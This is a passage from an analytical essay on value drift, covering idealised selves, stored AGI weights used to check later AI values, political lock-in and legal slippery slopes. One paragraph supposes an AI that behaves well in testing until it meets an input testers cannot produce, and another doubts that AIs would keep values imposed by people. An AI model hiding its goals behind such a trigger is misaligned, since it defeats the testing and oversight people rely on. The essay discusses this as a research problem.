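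A third option is to use whichever procedure the idealised self would approve. Carlsmith objects that "self-ratification is too cheap". If someone brainwashed him into wanting only paperclips, he would probably look back on the brainwashing as the moment he came to see the truth. Armstrong 7 could approve of his own history just as easily. Adding supervisors doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself spending a thousand years checking each step, but wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, and who would check the checkers.

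As a remedy, one commenter on the essay suggested a chain of small, acceptable steps, with each step approved from the one before. The commenter expected this to be useful only for a few steps, while people fix the most obviously broken and urgent things. Even those steps, the commenter thought, would involve value judgements. Carlsmith thought this was a reasonable version to defer to.

He also considers the hope that all reasonable procedures converge. They might, or they might at least all rule out some things, such as torturing cats, as mistakes. But he can also imagine an idea so infectious that every version of him adopts it on the way to full information, even though it is in some sense wrong. Changing the procedure would not expose such an error, because every procedure would lead to it.

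Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are only advisers, and that each person must choose how far to listen to them. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self even if every procedure leads to it. This supports Armstrong 1's refusal, but it also lets the eighteenth-century man reject a self who had come to believe in equal rights. On Carlsmith's view, the man is mistaken only if his refusal conflicts with other things he values.

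### Whether a bad person's extrapolated values would be bad

In 2026, participants on LessWrong argued about this using Vladimir Putin as the example. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) asks what Putin would want if he no longer had to hold on to power, could learn any fact and could make himself wiser. Habryka thinks Putin has done terrible things, but argues that rulers like him have to crush rivals and buy off cronies to survive. Without that pressure, they would still have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty that most humans share. Habryka expects that the great majority of people, including bad ones, would end up wanting a world full of flourishing beings.

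He sets a low standard, asking only whether such a future would be better than an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values. He also argues that a vengeful ruler would probably torment a limited number of enemies, while flourishing could spread much further. One critic replied that a future in which even one person is tortured for as long as physics allows would be worse than no future at all, so the two disagree even about what counts as a good result.

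Other critics doubted that reflection removes cruelty. Some people enjoy power over others for its own sake, and their aim would be to make their victims suffer. A religious zealot might want to see sinners in hell because God commands it. He could then lose his faith but keep the wish, because it has become his idea of a just world. Habryka had replied that hardly anyone with an intact mind would choose to keep believing important falsehoods, but that doesn't answer this case, in which the preference remains after the false belief has gone.

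One commenter described a man who hates Bob so intensely that he protects the hatred from his own reflection. He sees that Bob would suffer less if he let the hatred go, so he reflects only in ways that keep Bob in pain. He is using Armstrong's veto for the same reason, which is that he has looked ahead and dislikes what he would become. Habryka thought this looked more like a dysfunctional loop than something people would endorse on reflection. He put the chance that Putin has an active taste for torture at about 3 per cent. Another participant worried more that a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would never reflect on his values at all.

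None of these estimates is based on a worked-out procedure. One critic said that without an exact definition of CEV, nobody can tell whether the process would heal a cruel person or drive a kind one mad. Habryka agreed that there was more to do but thought the existing description was good enough for this discussion. It may be good enough to show that people who are cruel under pressure aren't necessarily cruel at heart. But if Carlsmith is right that the same person can end up with different values under different procedures, anyone making a forecast about one ruler needs to specify which procedure he will go through.

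In the comments on another post, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), two participants disagreed about whether the order in which someone learns things matters. One argued that even Hitler would become a different man if he learned, in any order, what his hatred had brought him. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence, supports part of this, because someone who applies it correctly to the same evidence reaches the same probabilities in any order.

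The other participant gave the example of beer, which most people dislike at first. Someone who keeps drinking it may come to enjoy it and be glad he persisted, while someone who stops after one glass won't miss it. The first participant answered that tastes depend on hidden beliefs about what is good for us. He recalled being prescribed an opioid so pleasant that he thought about it for a month, but when he later tried it again, he didn't enjoy it. Some tastes do disappear in this way when people learn more, but two people could know all the same facts about beer, and only the one who had learned to like it would want another glass.

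## Checking later values against a stored original

Developers can save a copy of an AI's neural weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and run it years later, so people could ask the earlier version about changes in the AI's values. Nobody can do this with a person who has learned to like beer, because the self who disliked it is gone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that a society with artificial general intelligence (AGI) could use such copies to keep its values for millions of years. By AGI, they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

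The philosopher William MacAskill restates the proposal in the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He imagines a dominant power, such as a world government, that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely.

1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so, for instance by making all military and police robots obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear.
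3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places.
4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving the job to the Supreme Court.

### How the original would stop a chain

Suppose the constitution bars officials from reading private messages without a judge's order. The AGI rules that software searching for bomb threats isn't reading. Some years later it allows searches for evidence of any crime, and after that it lets the software send officials summaries of suspicious messages. Eventually officials get a summary of everything anyone writes, without any judge's approval. Each ruling goes only slightly further than the last, so an AGI that has learned from the earlier rulings might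 find the next one reasonable.

The reloaded original hasn't learned from any of them. It is given a description of what officials now do, along with any facts it needs, and compares that directly with the rule as it first understood it. It might accept the bomb searches and reject the summaries. Similarly, a stored copy of Gandhi at 100 would refuse the sixth pill, even if the living Gandhi would take it.

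Checking later values against the original, rather than the previous version, keeps small shifts from adding up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a guarantee that passes down a line of AI systems, each of which refuses to help build a successor that lacks it. If each system judges its successor by its own reading of the guarantee and tolerates a shift of one percentage point, the reading could move by fifty points over fifty successions. If each successor were checked against the original with the same tolerance, the total shift could never exceed one point. The paper acknowledges that making any guarantee last over many generations of AI would be harder than steering a single system, which is already difficult.

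The original has to learn about the present before it can judge it, and learning might change its values, a problem the head teacher test also had. Finnveden and colleagues suggest running several copies and telling them the facts in different orders. If the verdicts depend on the order, something other than the facts is influencing them. A majority vote can remove random errors. If each copy independently had a 1 per cent chance of reaching the wrong verdict, a majority of three would be wrong about once in 3,400 votes, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.

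Voting doesn't help if the same persuasive argument misleads every copy. In that case, less informed copies could examine a summary of the reasoning and raise the alarm. As a last resort, the institution could keep its AIs away from the argument, or even stop all philosophical inquiry that might change their values. Finnveden and colleagues point out that values could then survive even if reflection would have shown them to be incoherent.

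### Alignment, security and political control

The first step assumes that people can give an AGI the goal they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in needs only a relatively easy version of this, because the AGI doesn't have to be smarter than people, and a dominant power has no competitors to keep up with and so can use slow and expensive methods of checking. But if the first AGI has a subtly wrong goal, the stored copies will have it too, and reloading them won't reveal the error.

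Testing might not reveal the mistake. An AI could behave well until it saw an input its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. The institution would need to supervise the AI closely whenever such an input appeared, or be able to read its intentions from its internal computations.

*Against Coercion* (2026) is more pessimistic. It doubts that an advanced AI would keep values that people imposed on it through a constitution, and recommends treating AIs as agents who value their own autonomy and can respect other people's for the same reason. This objection seems strongest against the working AGIs, which have years to change their minds. A copy saved on the first day has not had that time, though it might begin to reconsider once someone wakes it and asks it to think.

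Storing the original safely looks easier. Software can correct small errors in the data, and copies in many places would survive a local disaster. But someone could tamper with the copies or pass off a different AI as the original. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need over weapons and other destructive capabilities.

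Somebody also has to act on the original's verdict. In the proposal, a dominant power can do this because loyal AIs run its army and police. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of one perfectly loyal model. Finnveden and colleagues also consider assigning an AGI to watch each person, which they think would probably be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power, or escaping into space. They estimate that renting hardware roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world economy produces, but they expect the price to fall a great deal.

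The paper mostly argues that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one. It expresses the most confidence about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could avoid new challenges by giving up growth and new technology. Even so, the paper has no argument that rules out every source of drift.

### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

Finnveden and colleagues consider a feature of the future locked in at a particular time if two things are true.

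- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability.

They are especially concerned about global value lock-in, after which powerful actors hold only a few of the values they might have held and are very unlikely to adopt others.

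On this definition, a locked-in feature can keep changing. After ten thousand draws from Page's first urn, the colour of each new ball is still random, but the long-run proportion of maroon balls is nearly settled. *What is lock-in* reports a narrower definition from Riedel in 2021, which requires a single highest-level AGI decision-maker whose values don't change.

The philosopher Toby Ord described lock-in as making key aspects of the future almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because the difficulty of changing something depends on who is trying, which is hard to specify when some of the actors are AIs built to dislike change. They concede that their own definition treats a ruler who rashly imposes his current opinions the same as a society that has thought carefully and is unlikely to change its mind.

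MacAskill considers theirs the best definition available, but he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" because "lock-in" suggests that nobody could leave, when those in power may simply not want to. He also sees no sharp line between lock-in and lesser forms of path dependence, because uncertainty can shrink by any amount. In a footnote to the version of the essay in Forethought's *Better Futures*, he adds that the word "lock-in" had confused readers of his drafts and could make people underestimate their influence on the future. His term covers effects that might easily not have happened, last for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifespan, and change how good people should expect the future to be.

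### Whether present effects wash out

Many people doubt that anything done now, short of causing or preventing extinction, could have lasting effects. They expect the effects to "wash out", meaning that after some point an action makes at most a negligible predictable difference to how good the future is. Throughout history, later generations have overturned the values and institutions of earlier ones, and sceptics expect this to continue.

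MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably too, until it settles in a slot. Values have kept changing partly because people die and can't fully control what their successors will want. Advanced technology could remove both limits.

He imagines Stalin training an AGI that closely imitates his personality, then filling the government, police and army with copies. *AGI and Lock-in* gives mixed evidence on how much difference immortality alone would make. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. If so, the loyal copies would help Stalin keep power more than a longer life would.

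People could preserve their values after they die by designing successors who share them. They will be able to choose the preferences of the AIs they build, and perhaps eventually those of their children. MacAskill expects that a future dictator's subjects would sincerely support the dictator because they had been designed to. He also worries that parents in freer societies could end moral progress by designing their children to agree with them, if that progress depends on new generations seeing things differently from their parents.

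But people who can pass on their values exactly might still not do so. Parents might make their children slightly more ambitious than themselves, and those children might do the same with theirs. After a few generations, this could produce people the first parents would never have chosen to create.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in how good the future might be by about a third. The narrower range of outcomes could be better or worse, since immortal rulers might entrench their mistakes or have more time to learn from them.

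### Preferences that protect themselves

People may also become able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious believer could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would change his mind. MacAskill's example of a self-protective preference is wanting to obey a religious teacher and wanting to keep that preference.

Suppose someone adopts this preference during a difficult year. It makes only a small difference to her life at first, and she means to reconsider it later. But when the time comes, she still has the preference, and it gives her a reason to keep it. The man who hated Bob protected his hatred in a similar way. People with adaptive preferences in von Weizsäcker's sense also tend to favour staying where they are, but a new experience might still change their tastes, while she has chosen to want no such change.

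Her first step therefore matters more than its immediate effects suggest. The order of steps could matter too. In a footnote, MacAskill suggests that people with intransitive preferences may be especially sensitive to the conditions under which they make their preferences consistent. At setting 25, the self-torturer might do this by caring less about money, but at setting 800, in agony, he might do it by minding pain less and then happily continue to 1,000.

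### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler could start with temporary control and make it permanent. MacAskill describes leaders who can probably stay in power for ten years and use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine lengthened their life expectancy faster than they aged.

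Longer periods of power don't make power permanent unless the risk of losing it in each period also falls. Suppose each period is twice as long as the last, but the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each one. Their chance of surviving ten periods, more than 10,000 years, is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and over enough periods it falls towards zero. If the risk instead halves with each new period, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

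MacAskill states the general rule using the hazard rate h(t), the risk of losing power at time t if it has lasted until then. The probability of lasting until time t is S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds). Power can last forever only if the risk added up over all time is finite.

Lock-in can therefore also happen through a series of small steps. A world that agrees only to ban the most destructive weapons may need inspectors, and then a shared AI system to enforce the ban. Once that system exists, using it to enforce other rules takes little extra effort. Finnveden and colleagues similarly observe that most of the effort needed for stability may come early, and that a society could end up with highly stable values without any clear moment when it locked them in.

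### Keeping the original's mistakes

Checking against a stored original preserves its mistakes as reliably as its good judgements. Madison owned slaves, so a country that let his views decide who was entitled to liberty would have needed a slaveholder's approval to abolish slavery. The first self's veto in Armstrong's chain has the same drawback. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that any values built into governing systems will leave out moral considerations that people later recognise as crucial. Without the check, later people can correct these omissions, but small steps can also lead them to accept something monstrous.

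Finnveden and colleagues propose a middle course: the institution resists every change except those that come from sources it has approved, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The original would then judge a change by how it came about rather than by whether it likes the result. It would reject a new reading of the privacy rule that developed from the AGI's own rulings, but accept one that citizens had debated and voted for.

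Checking later values against a stored original would protect a society from changes nobody had openly decided on. It would do less against Armstrong's chain, where every change comes from sincere moral reflection, or against a long series of votes that each approve a little more surveillance. The founders could require a later vote between the current law and the original one, much as parliaments vote between a bill and the status quo. But if the voters' values have changed by then, they may still prefer the current law.

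An advantage of Finnveden and colleagues' test, in which copies learn the facts in different orders, is that it doesn't assume the original is right. If copies come to oppose slavery whatever they learn first, it is less likely that a particular sequence of arguments led them there. If they oppose it only after hearing the arguments in one order, that is a reason to look more closely, though it doesn't show which copies are mistaken.

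### When to leave a decision to later people

A government faces a similar choice when it plans a large, irreversible investment in a climate technology. If it waits, scientists may find a better one. But a party that cares less about the climate may win the next election and make the decision instead.

Economists can model this as a series of generations, each of which either makes an irreversible decision or leaves it to the next. Later generations know more, but their values have drifted. Each generation's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the decision and the one it would have made with full knowledge. If learning and drift are both steady, the benefit of learning grows in proportion to the wait, but the loss from drift grows with the square of the wait. For example, waiting k generations might be worth 7k − 2k² to the generation that waits.

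| Generations waited | Gain from learning | Cost of drift | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| 4 | 28 | 32 | −4 |
| 8 | 56 | 128 | −72 |

Every generation would like to wait for the next, since waiting one generation is worth 5 units. If generation 9 must decide and the earlier generations are myopic, each earlier one passes the decision on, and the first generation ends up 72 units worse off than if it had decided for itself.

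Foresighted generations reason backwards, as Gandhi did. Generations 6, 7 and 8 would be willing to wait for generation 9 to decide. Generation 5 wouldn't, so it would decide itself, and generations 2, 3 and 4 would be happy to leave the decision to it. But generation 1 would have to wait four generations, so it decides at once. It would have preferred generation 3 to decide, but it knows that generation 3 would pass the decision on, so everyone loses what two more generations could have learned.

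How soon a charity should spend its money also depends on the kind of drift it faces. If it has a small chance each year of abandoning its purpose, it can treat that chance as one more risk of waiting. If its values are certain to shift slightly each year, its judgement about when to stop waiting will shift too, so it may need to spend much sooner.

With a stored original, generation 1 could wait until generation 9 had learned everything it could, then have the original decide using that knowledge. Generation 1 would gain 56 and lose nothing to drift, but generation 9 would have to live with a decision based on values eight generations old. If the model counts every generation's dissatisfaction equally, the loss would only move to other people. Generation 1 would also miss out if some of the drift was really moral learning.

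### Whether competition would displace the original

Even a perfect original doesn't help if the people who consult it lose power to those who don't. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), the AI researcher argues that human values came from competition for scarce resources and so aren't arbitrary. If competition continues among AIs, it may keep shaping values.

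A group with fixed values could try to compete as hard as its rivals and later spend its gains on what it values. But it would have to check every successor and distant colony against its original values, while a group that accepted any thriving successor could skip the checks. If both groups started at the same size, and the first doubled every eleven years and the second every ten, the second would be eight times as large as the first after 330 years. New kinds of AI could widen the gap, because the first group would have to learn how to check each one before using it.

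In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (July 2025), Carlsmith extends this problem to "locust-like" values, whose holders care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. One reader who replied to Carlsmith thought it about 80 per cent likely that territory in space will be easier to defend than to conquer, and estimated the expected loss from unrestrained locusts at only about 20 per cent of the future's value. If defence is easier, slow and careful groups could keep what they had, but they would still be at a disadvantage in the race to claim empty territory.

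Finnveden and colleagues reply that values affect who wins only while the competitors are fairly evenly matched. A sufficiently dominant institution could keep its original in charge by stopping rivals from growing, and even by banning AI more advanced than its own. But MacAskill thinks a dictator, the extreme case of such dominance, is less likely to reflect extensively on his values because he never has to defend them in open debate. A ruler secure enough to preserve the original would have little reason to look for serious moral mistakes in it.

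## Laws passed one small step at a time

Legislators vote on one law at a time, and by the next proposal, some of them have retired and the law they start from has changed. A legislature has no stored earlier version of itself to consult about the latest bill. Opponents of a modest law often warn of a slippery slope, in which that law leads to a later one that few people would support today. A common reply is that nobody should reject a sound law for fear of having to set a sensible limit later.

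In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) examines how slippery slopes happen. He counts as a slippery slope any situation in which decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. In his account, voters can't be sure the line will stay where they want it, because they share the decision with people who disagree with them. The common reply to slippery slope arguments overlooks this by assuming that whoever draws the line later will want it in the same place.

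### When the first law makes the second one cheaper

Suppose a city is considering video cameras on its street lamps. Under plan A, the police wipe the tapes every day and don't use face recognition. Under plan B, they keep the tapes permanently and search them for faces. In Volokh's invented electorate, 20 per cent of people oppose any cameras, 20 per cent like A but oppose B, and 60 per cent like B and would settle for A. In each of the last two groups, three people in ten would still vote no because the cameras cost too much.

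| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| From no cameras to A | 14 + 42 = 56% |
| From no cameras straight to B | 42% |
| From A to B, once the cameras are up | 60% |

The city would reject B if somebody proposed it first. But it accepts A, and a few years later B costs less because the money for A is already spent, so everyone who likes B in principle votes for it, though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. The 14 per cent who wanted A and nothing more have helped to bring about the result they like least.

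A first law can also remove a legal obstacle to enforcing a later one. The US Constitution does not let the police search every house in a city for guns. If owners have to register their guns and a later law bans those guns, the register may give the police grounds to search the homes of registered owners who haven't handed theirs in. Volokh notes that confiscation eventually followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but says it is impossible to be sure that registration helped cause it.

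*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, by the economists Rizzo and Whitman, describes how a first law can give people a new reason to want a second. If taxpayers fund everyone's healthcare, they also pay for other people's risky habits, and they may start to favour rules about diet or dangerous sports that they would once have thought intrusive. California has required all motorcyclists to wear helmets since 1992, partly because taxpayers were bearing most of the cost of their accidents.

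A halfway position can also be unstable for reasons other than money. Some people would rather keep marijuana legal but think a ban everyone ignores is worse than a strict one, because it leads to contempt for the law. In another of Volokh's invented electorates, 60 per cent vote for a lightly enforced ban, and 60 per cent then vote to enforce it harshly, though only 50 per cent would have gone straight from legal marijuana to the harsh ban. He gets the same figures for school vouchers, where some voters want no vouchers but would rather include religious schools than discriminate against them.

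### Three groups and three options

Three equal groups of voters are enough to produce this kind of slide. Let 0 stand for no cameras, and A and B for the two plans.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | 0 | B |
| Two | 0 | B | A |
| Three | B | A | 0 |

Group one wants limited cameras. Group two would rather not buy any, but wants them fully used if the city has them. Group three wants as much surveillance as possible.

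Groups one and three vote for A over 0. Groups two and three then vote for B over A. But groups one and two prefer 0 to B, so two-thirds of the city would rather return to where it started. Each group has kept the same transitive ranking throughout, and only the majority's preferences are cyclic. Group three now has its first choice and will see nothing to correct, whereas the three committee members all liked their result less than the start and could agree that things had gone wrong.

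The result lasts only until somebody puts 0 to the vote again. Then 0 wins, and the city could vote for A a second time and repeat the cycle indefinitely. Rizzo and Whitman point out that it often won't, because reversing a policy can cost too much. Lawmaking rules that should slow change down may also protect B by blocking a return to 0. A new law usually has to pass two houses and get an executive's signature, which Volokh represents by requiring 55 per cent of the vote. In his marijuana example, both steps pass with 60 per cent, but a proposal to make the drug legal again gets only 50 per cent and fails.

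Some parliaments vote on the status quo last. This would prevent the slide if A and B were amendments to one bill, because B would be put to a final vote against 0 and lose. It doesn't help when A and B are separate laws passed years apart, because A is already the status quo when B is proposed, so B is compared with A instead of 0.

Group one can prevent the slide by voting against A. Groups one and two then have enough votes to keep the city at 0 and to defeat a later proposal to jump straight to B. Group one gets its second choice instead of its last. However, two-thirds of the city prefer A to 0 and don't get it, a loss that Volokh calls the "slippery slope inefficiency". The foresighted Gandhi suffered the same kind of loss when he stopped at 96 although he would have preferred 95.

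The city could avoid this loss if a constitution forbade B. Group one could then safely vote for A, which would pass and stay. Volokh therefore argues that a constitutional right can make modest regulation easier to pass. Gun owners who trust the courts to strike down a total ban have less reason to fight registration. Such a right works like a Schelling fence that judges enforce, though group one has to trust the judges not to change the limit.

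Volokh shows that this can also happen among judges by giving the same three rankings to a nine-member Supreme Court deciding which abusive words a government may ban. Four justices would allow a ban on all abusive epithets. The other five would rather protect every epithet than allow so broad a ban. Some of those five most prefer a narrow ban on racial, sexual and religious slurs, while the rest consider singling out those words the worst option. The court approves the narrow ban and then extends it to all epithets. Five of the nine still prefer protecting every epithet to the broad ban, but the broad ban survives if just one of them feels bound by precedent.

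### How far majority votes can wander

In 1976, Richard McKelvey proved a theorem about how far a series of majority votes could move a policy. It is a more restricted version of the 1979 result and has simple conditions.

- Policies are points in a space with at least two dimensions, such as tax and defence spending.
- Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy is closer to it.
- Voters choose between two policies at a time by simple majority.
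- No policy is a median in every direction. In two dimensions, such a median would be a point where any straight line drawn through it leaves no more than half the voters on either side.

Under these conditions, a finite series of votes can lead from any policy to any other. Three voters whose ideal points form a triangle are enough to meet the last condition.

With only one dimension, there is always a middle, and the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose that 30 per cent of voters want 0, 40 per cent want A and 30 per cent want B, and that both outer groups prefer A to the opposite extreme. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The moderates can join the voters who want B to move from 0 to A, then join those who want 0 to block a move to B. The three-group vote differs only because group two cares about value for money as well as the amount of surveillance.

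Real legislatures seldom move policy far from where it started. The theorem shows that a path exists, but somebody would have to find it and put the proposals forward in the right order, and Feld and colleagues showed that this sequence can be long when voters' opinions cluster around a centre. Legislatures also tend to vote on tax and defence in separate bills. Under the theorem's assumption about distance, a vote on tax alone has a middle position that no other tax rate can beat, and the same is true of defence, so policy settles. Requiring larger majorities also limits how far policy can move. Every winning side in the three-group vote has exactly two-thirds of the voters, so a rule that required more than two-thirds would have kept the city at 0.

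Moving from 0 to B takes only two votes, and nobody has to plan it, so it is a more realistic worry than a path through every possible policy.

### When people learn what is right from what is lawful

In the examples so far, voters keep their original opinions, but Volokh also describes how a law can change them. Most people have no time to study every public question, so they treat the law as evidence. Someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote might reason that Congress banned it, that Congress probably asked experts first, and that peyote is therefore probably dangerous. Volokh calls this sensible shortcut the is-ought heuristic. Once law A is in force, people who use the shortcut conclude that the principle behind A is sound, and they view any proposal B that seems to follow from the same principle more favorably.

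His main example began in 1979, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the police did not need a warrant to record the telephone numbers a person dialled. In 2001, Congress debated similar powers to record which e-mail addresses people wrote to and which web pages they visited. Supporters said this was just like recording telephone numbers, while opponents said a list of web pages reveals far more. Few people on either side asked whether the 1979 decision had been right.

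People may also draw a broader lesson from a law than lawmakers intended. They could conclude from red-light cameras that the police may photograph people while they are breaking the law. They could equally conclude that the government may record anything people do in public, which would justify a camera on every street. As the original debate fades from memory, campaigners for B can attach whichever lesson suits them to the law. Volokh expects the effect to be strongest among people who have no strong feelings already and who think the question is best left to experts.

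It is hard to say whether this mechanism changes values or only beliefs. The peyote example concerns a fact about a drug, so better information could correct a mistake. But a voter who comes to feel that telephone records aren't private may have acquired a new value. Volokh describes another mechanism that certainly works through belief, often false belief. If crime falls after a city passes a gun law, perhaps because the population has aged, voters may credit the law and support a stricter one.

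### When the first law changes who decides

A law can also change the outcome of later votes by changing the electorate. In another invented example, half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 per cent to 20, and the other half don't own guns and favour the ban by 75 per cent to 25, so 52.5 per cent of all voters oppose it. The legislature then requires new buyers to take expensive safety classes. Existing owners don't mind, because the rule doesn't affect them. But as some of them die or move away, fewer new owners replace them, until only 40 per cent of voters own guns. Neither group has changed its views, but opposition to the ban has fallen to 47 per cent, and the ban can pass.

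The owners who accepted the safety classes and the voters who later pass the ban are partly different people, so there is no single set of starting values for judging the series of laws. Most of the original owners would call the ban a defeat, while the later majority would say it got what it voted for.

New interests can have the same effect. If a legislature legalises marijuana sales but bans advertising, it creates an industry with money to spend on getting the ban lifted. A vote can also make a lobby look weaker. After the House of Representatives passed a bill on background checks for handgun buyers in 1991, Congressman Charles Schumer said that it had broken the "stranglehold" of the National Rifle Association. Legislators can't measure a lobby's strength directly, so they judge it by its record. After the vote, some who had feared the NRA might therefore support the next restriction.

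### When each change looks too small to fight

Suppose a legislator proposes a ban on .50-calibre rifles. The rifles are rare, hardly anyone knows an owner, and nobody claims the ban would affect public safety much. Most voters will care little and follow whichever politicians or newspapers they usually trust. Journalists like novelty, so they pay even less attention to the sixth or seventh law in a series than to the first. A voter who objects risks looking like a crank for fighting over one uncommon rifle. A long run of such laws could add up to a change that the same voters would have resisted if it had been proposed all at once.

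Some politicians have planned on this. The mayor of Stockton, California, who supported banning assault rifles, told a television interviewer in 1991 that change had to come "a step at a time". She thought gun owners' main fear was that the law would go further than most Americans wanted before people noticed.

Volokh also gives reasons to doubt that small steps always work. Someone who wants to raise a tax from 20 to 40 per cent may find one big fight easier than ten fights over 2 percentage points each, because some voters oppose any increase. People may also lose patience with a series of changes that don't seem to achieve anything. He claims only that opposition to many small changes is sometimes weaker than opposition to one large one. Researchers can test this more easily in the laboratory than in a legislature.

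### Vague words and earlier cases

Legislators can ignore what their predecessors decided, but judges usually have to treat similar cases alike, and Rizzo and Whitman show how this can take a vague rule far from where it started. Suppose every case falls on a scale from 0, the clearest case against some action, to 1, the clearest case for it, and judges consider two cases similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. A court takes the action in a case at 0.95. The next case is at 0.9, which is similar, so the court follows its precedent, and it does the same at 0.85 and 0.8. After seventeen steps it reaches 0.1 and takes the action in a case that plainly doesn't warrant it. If the first cases had come from the other end of the scale, the same reasoning could have led the court to do nothing in a case that plainly warranted action.

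As in the sorites paradox, similarity isn't transitive. A judge could avoid the slide by comparing each new case with the first one instead of the latest. But by the same measure of similarity, she would then refuse to act at 0.85, which may still be an obvious case for acting.

This can happen even when judges disagree about the law, and their disagreement can make it easier. Rizzo and Whitman quote an example from the legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg. One judge would allow everything up to and including case *n*, but not the alarming case B just beyond it. A second judge would have stopped before *n*, but sees no real difference between *n* and B. After the first judge allows *n*, the second respects that precedent and, to be consistent, allows B, which neither judge would have allowed alone.

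Sympathy can have a similar effect. A judge might want to release a poor and well-meaning defendant from a contract he signed without thinking. If no judge has made such an exception before, making one could damage her reputation. But once a few especially soft-hearted judges have done so, the next exception looks less eccentric, and the judge who makes it puts her reputation at less risk. Eventually, the courts may enforce contracts less strictly than any judge would have dared to propose at the start, and less strictly than most of them think wise.

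A sharp rule may only shift the argument from whether a case meets the rule to whether the rule should change. Rizzo and Whitman describe a professor who gives make-up exams only to students with a doctor's note. A student whose great-aunt has died can't claim to meet the rule, so he argues that it should have an exception for deaths in the family. Judges can often both apply and revise rules, so they face both kinds of argument. Rizzo and Whitman conclude that slides are more likely when the theories behind the rules are vague, or when the people applying the rules hold different theories.

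### Whether people can predict that their values will get worse

Many first steps are never followed by a second. Volokh accepts that every country lives with some limits on speech and some police searches, and that a society which refused every first step could have no police. Courts sometimes stop even after moving far down a slippery slope. Volokh reports that the Supreme Court once came within one vote of abandoning its rule that the Constitution does not protect obscenity, partly because the justices found the rule so hard to apply, but it kept the rule.

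The philosopher Anneli Jefferson raises a different objection, that it is conceptually odd to predict that our own values will get worse. A legislator who thinks B is wrong has reasons for thinking so, and would normally expect them to keep persuading her. If she changes her mind, it may be because of a better argument. She can't easily predict today that she will one day be mistaken in approving of B.

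The objection is strongest against slopes on which everyone comes to think differently, and weak against the camera vote or the handgun vote, where nobody's values change. Volokh needs to predict only that other people will go wrong, which is not an odd prediction to make. Rizzo and Whitman discuss a related complaint, that warnings about slippery slopes favour today's values over tomorrow's. They reply that people can object to the circumstances a law will create without objecting to anyone's future values. Taxpayers who regulate each other's diets may be acting sensibly, given the bills they have to pay, and still wish that nobody had put them in that position. Rizzo and Whitman add that people can have preferences about which values to acquire. Someone who knows that power has made others callous can fear that it will do the same to her, as Gandhi feared the pills.

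But she may also be wrong to fear the change. Volokh considers people who oppose a broad market in human organs but might reconsider after seeing a small one work well. He remarks that what some people call "learning" others call "desensitization". He thinks an opponent of B could still reasonably support A if she has some doubt about her own view of B and is fairly confident that any experience that persuades her fellow voters would persuade her too. If she expects it to persuade only the others, she should vote against A.

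### Emancipation by degrees

Small legal steps have sometimes led to much better laws. *On Slippery Slopes*, a 2018 article in the journal *Philosophy*, cites the abolitionist Frederick Douglass on how limited emancipation would lead to general emancipation. In July 1861, three months into the American Civil War, Congress declared that the Union was not fighting to overthrow slavery. The following April, it freed the enslaved people of the District of Columbia. Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation of January 1863 declared enslaved people free in most of the Confederacy, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the country.

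Judged by the position Congress had taken in 1861, abolition was the wrong outcome. A defender of slavery who warned that freeing a few people would lead to freeing everyone would have been right about what would happen, but wrong to treat it as a reason to refuse. The nearly four million enslaved people had no vote on any of the steps, and they did not need to learn anything along the way to want freedom. When some of the people affected by a chain of changes have no say at its start, the starting values are only those of the people in charge.

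How much each step helped cause the next is less certain. The war was changing what Congress could do and what Northern voters would accept, and it might have ended slavery even if the first measures had failed.

### How often the warnings come true

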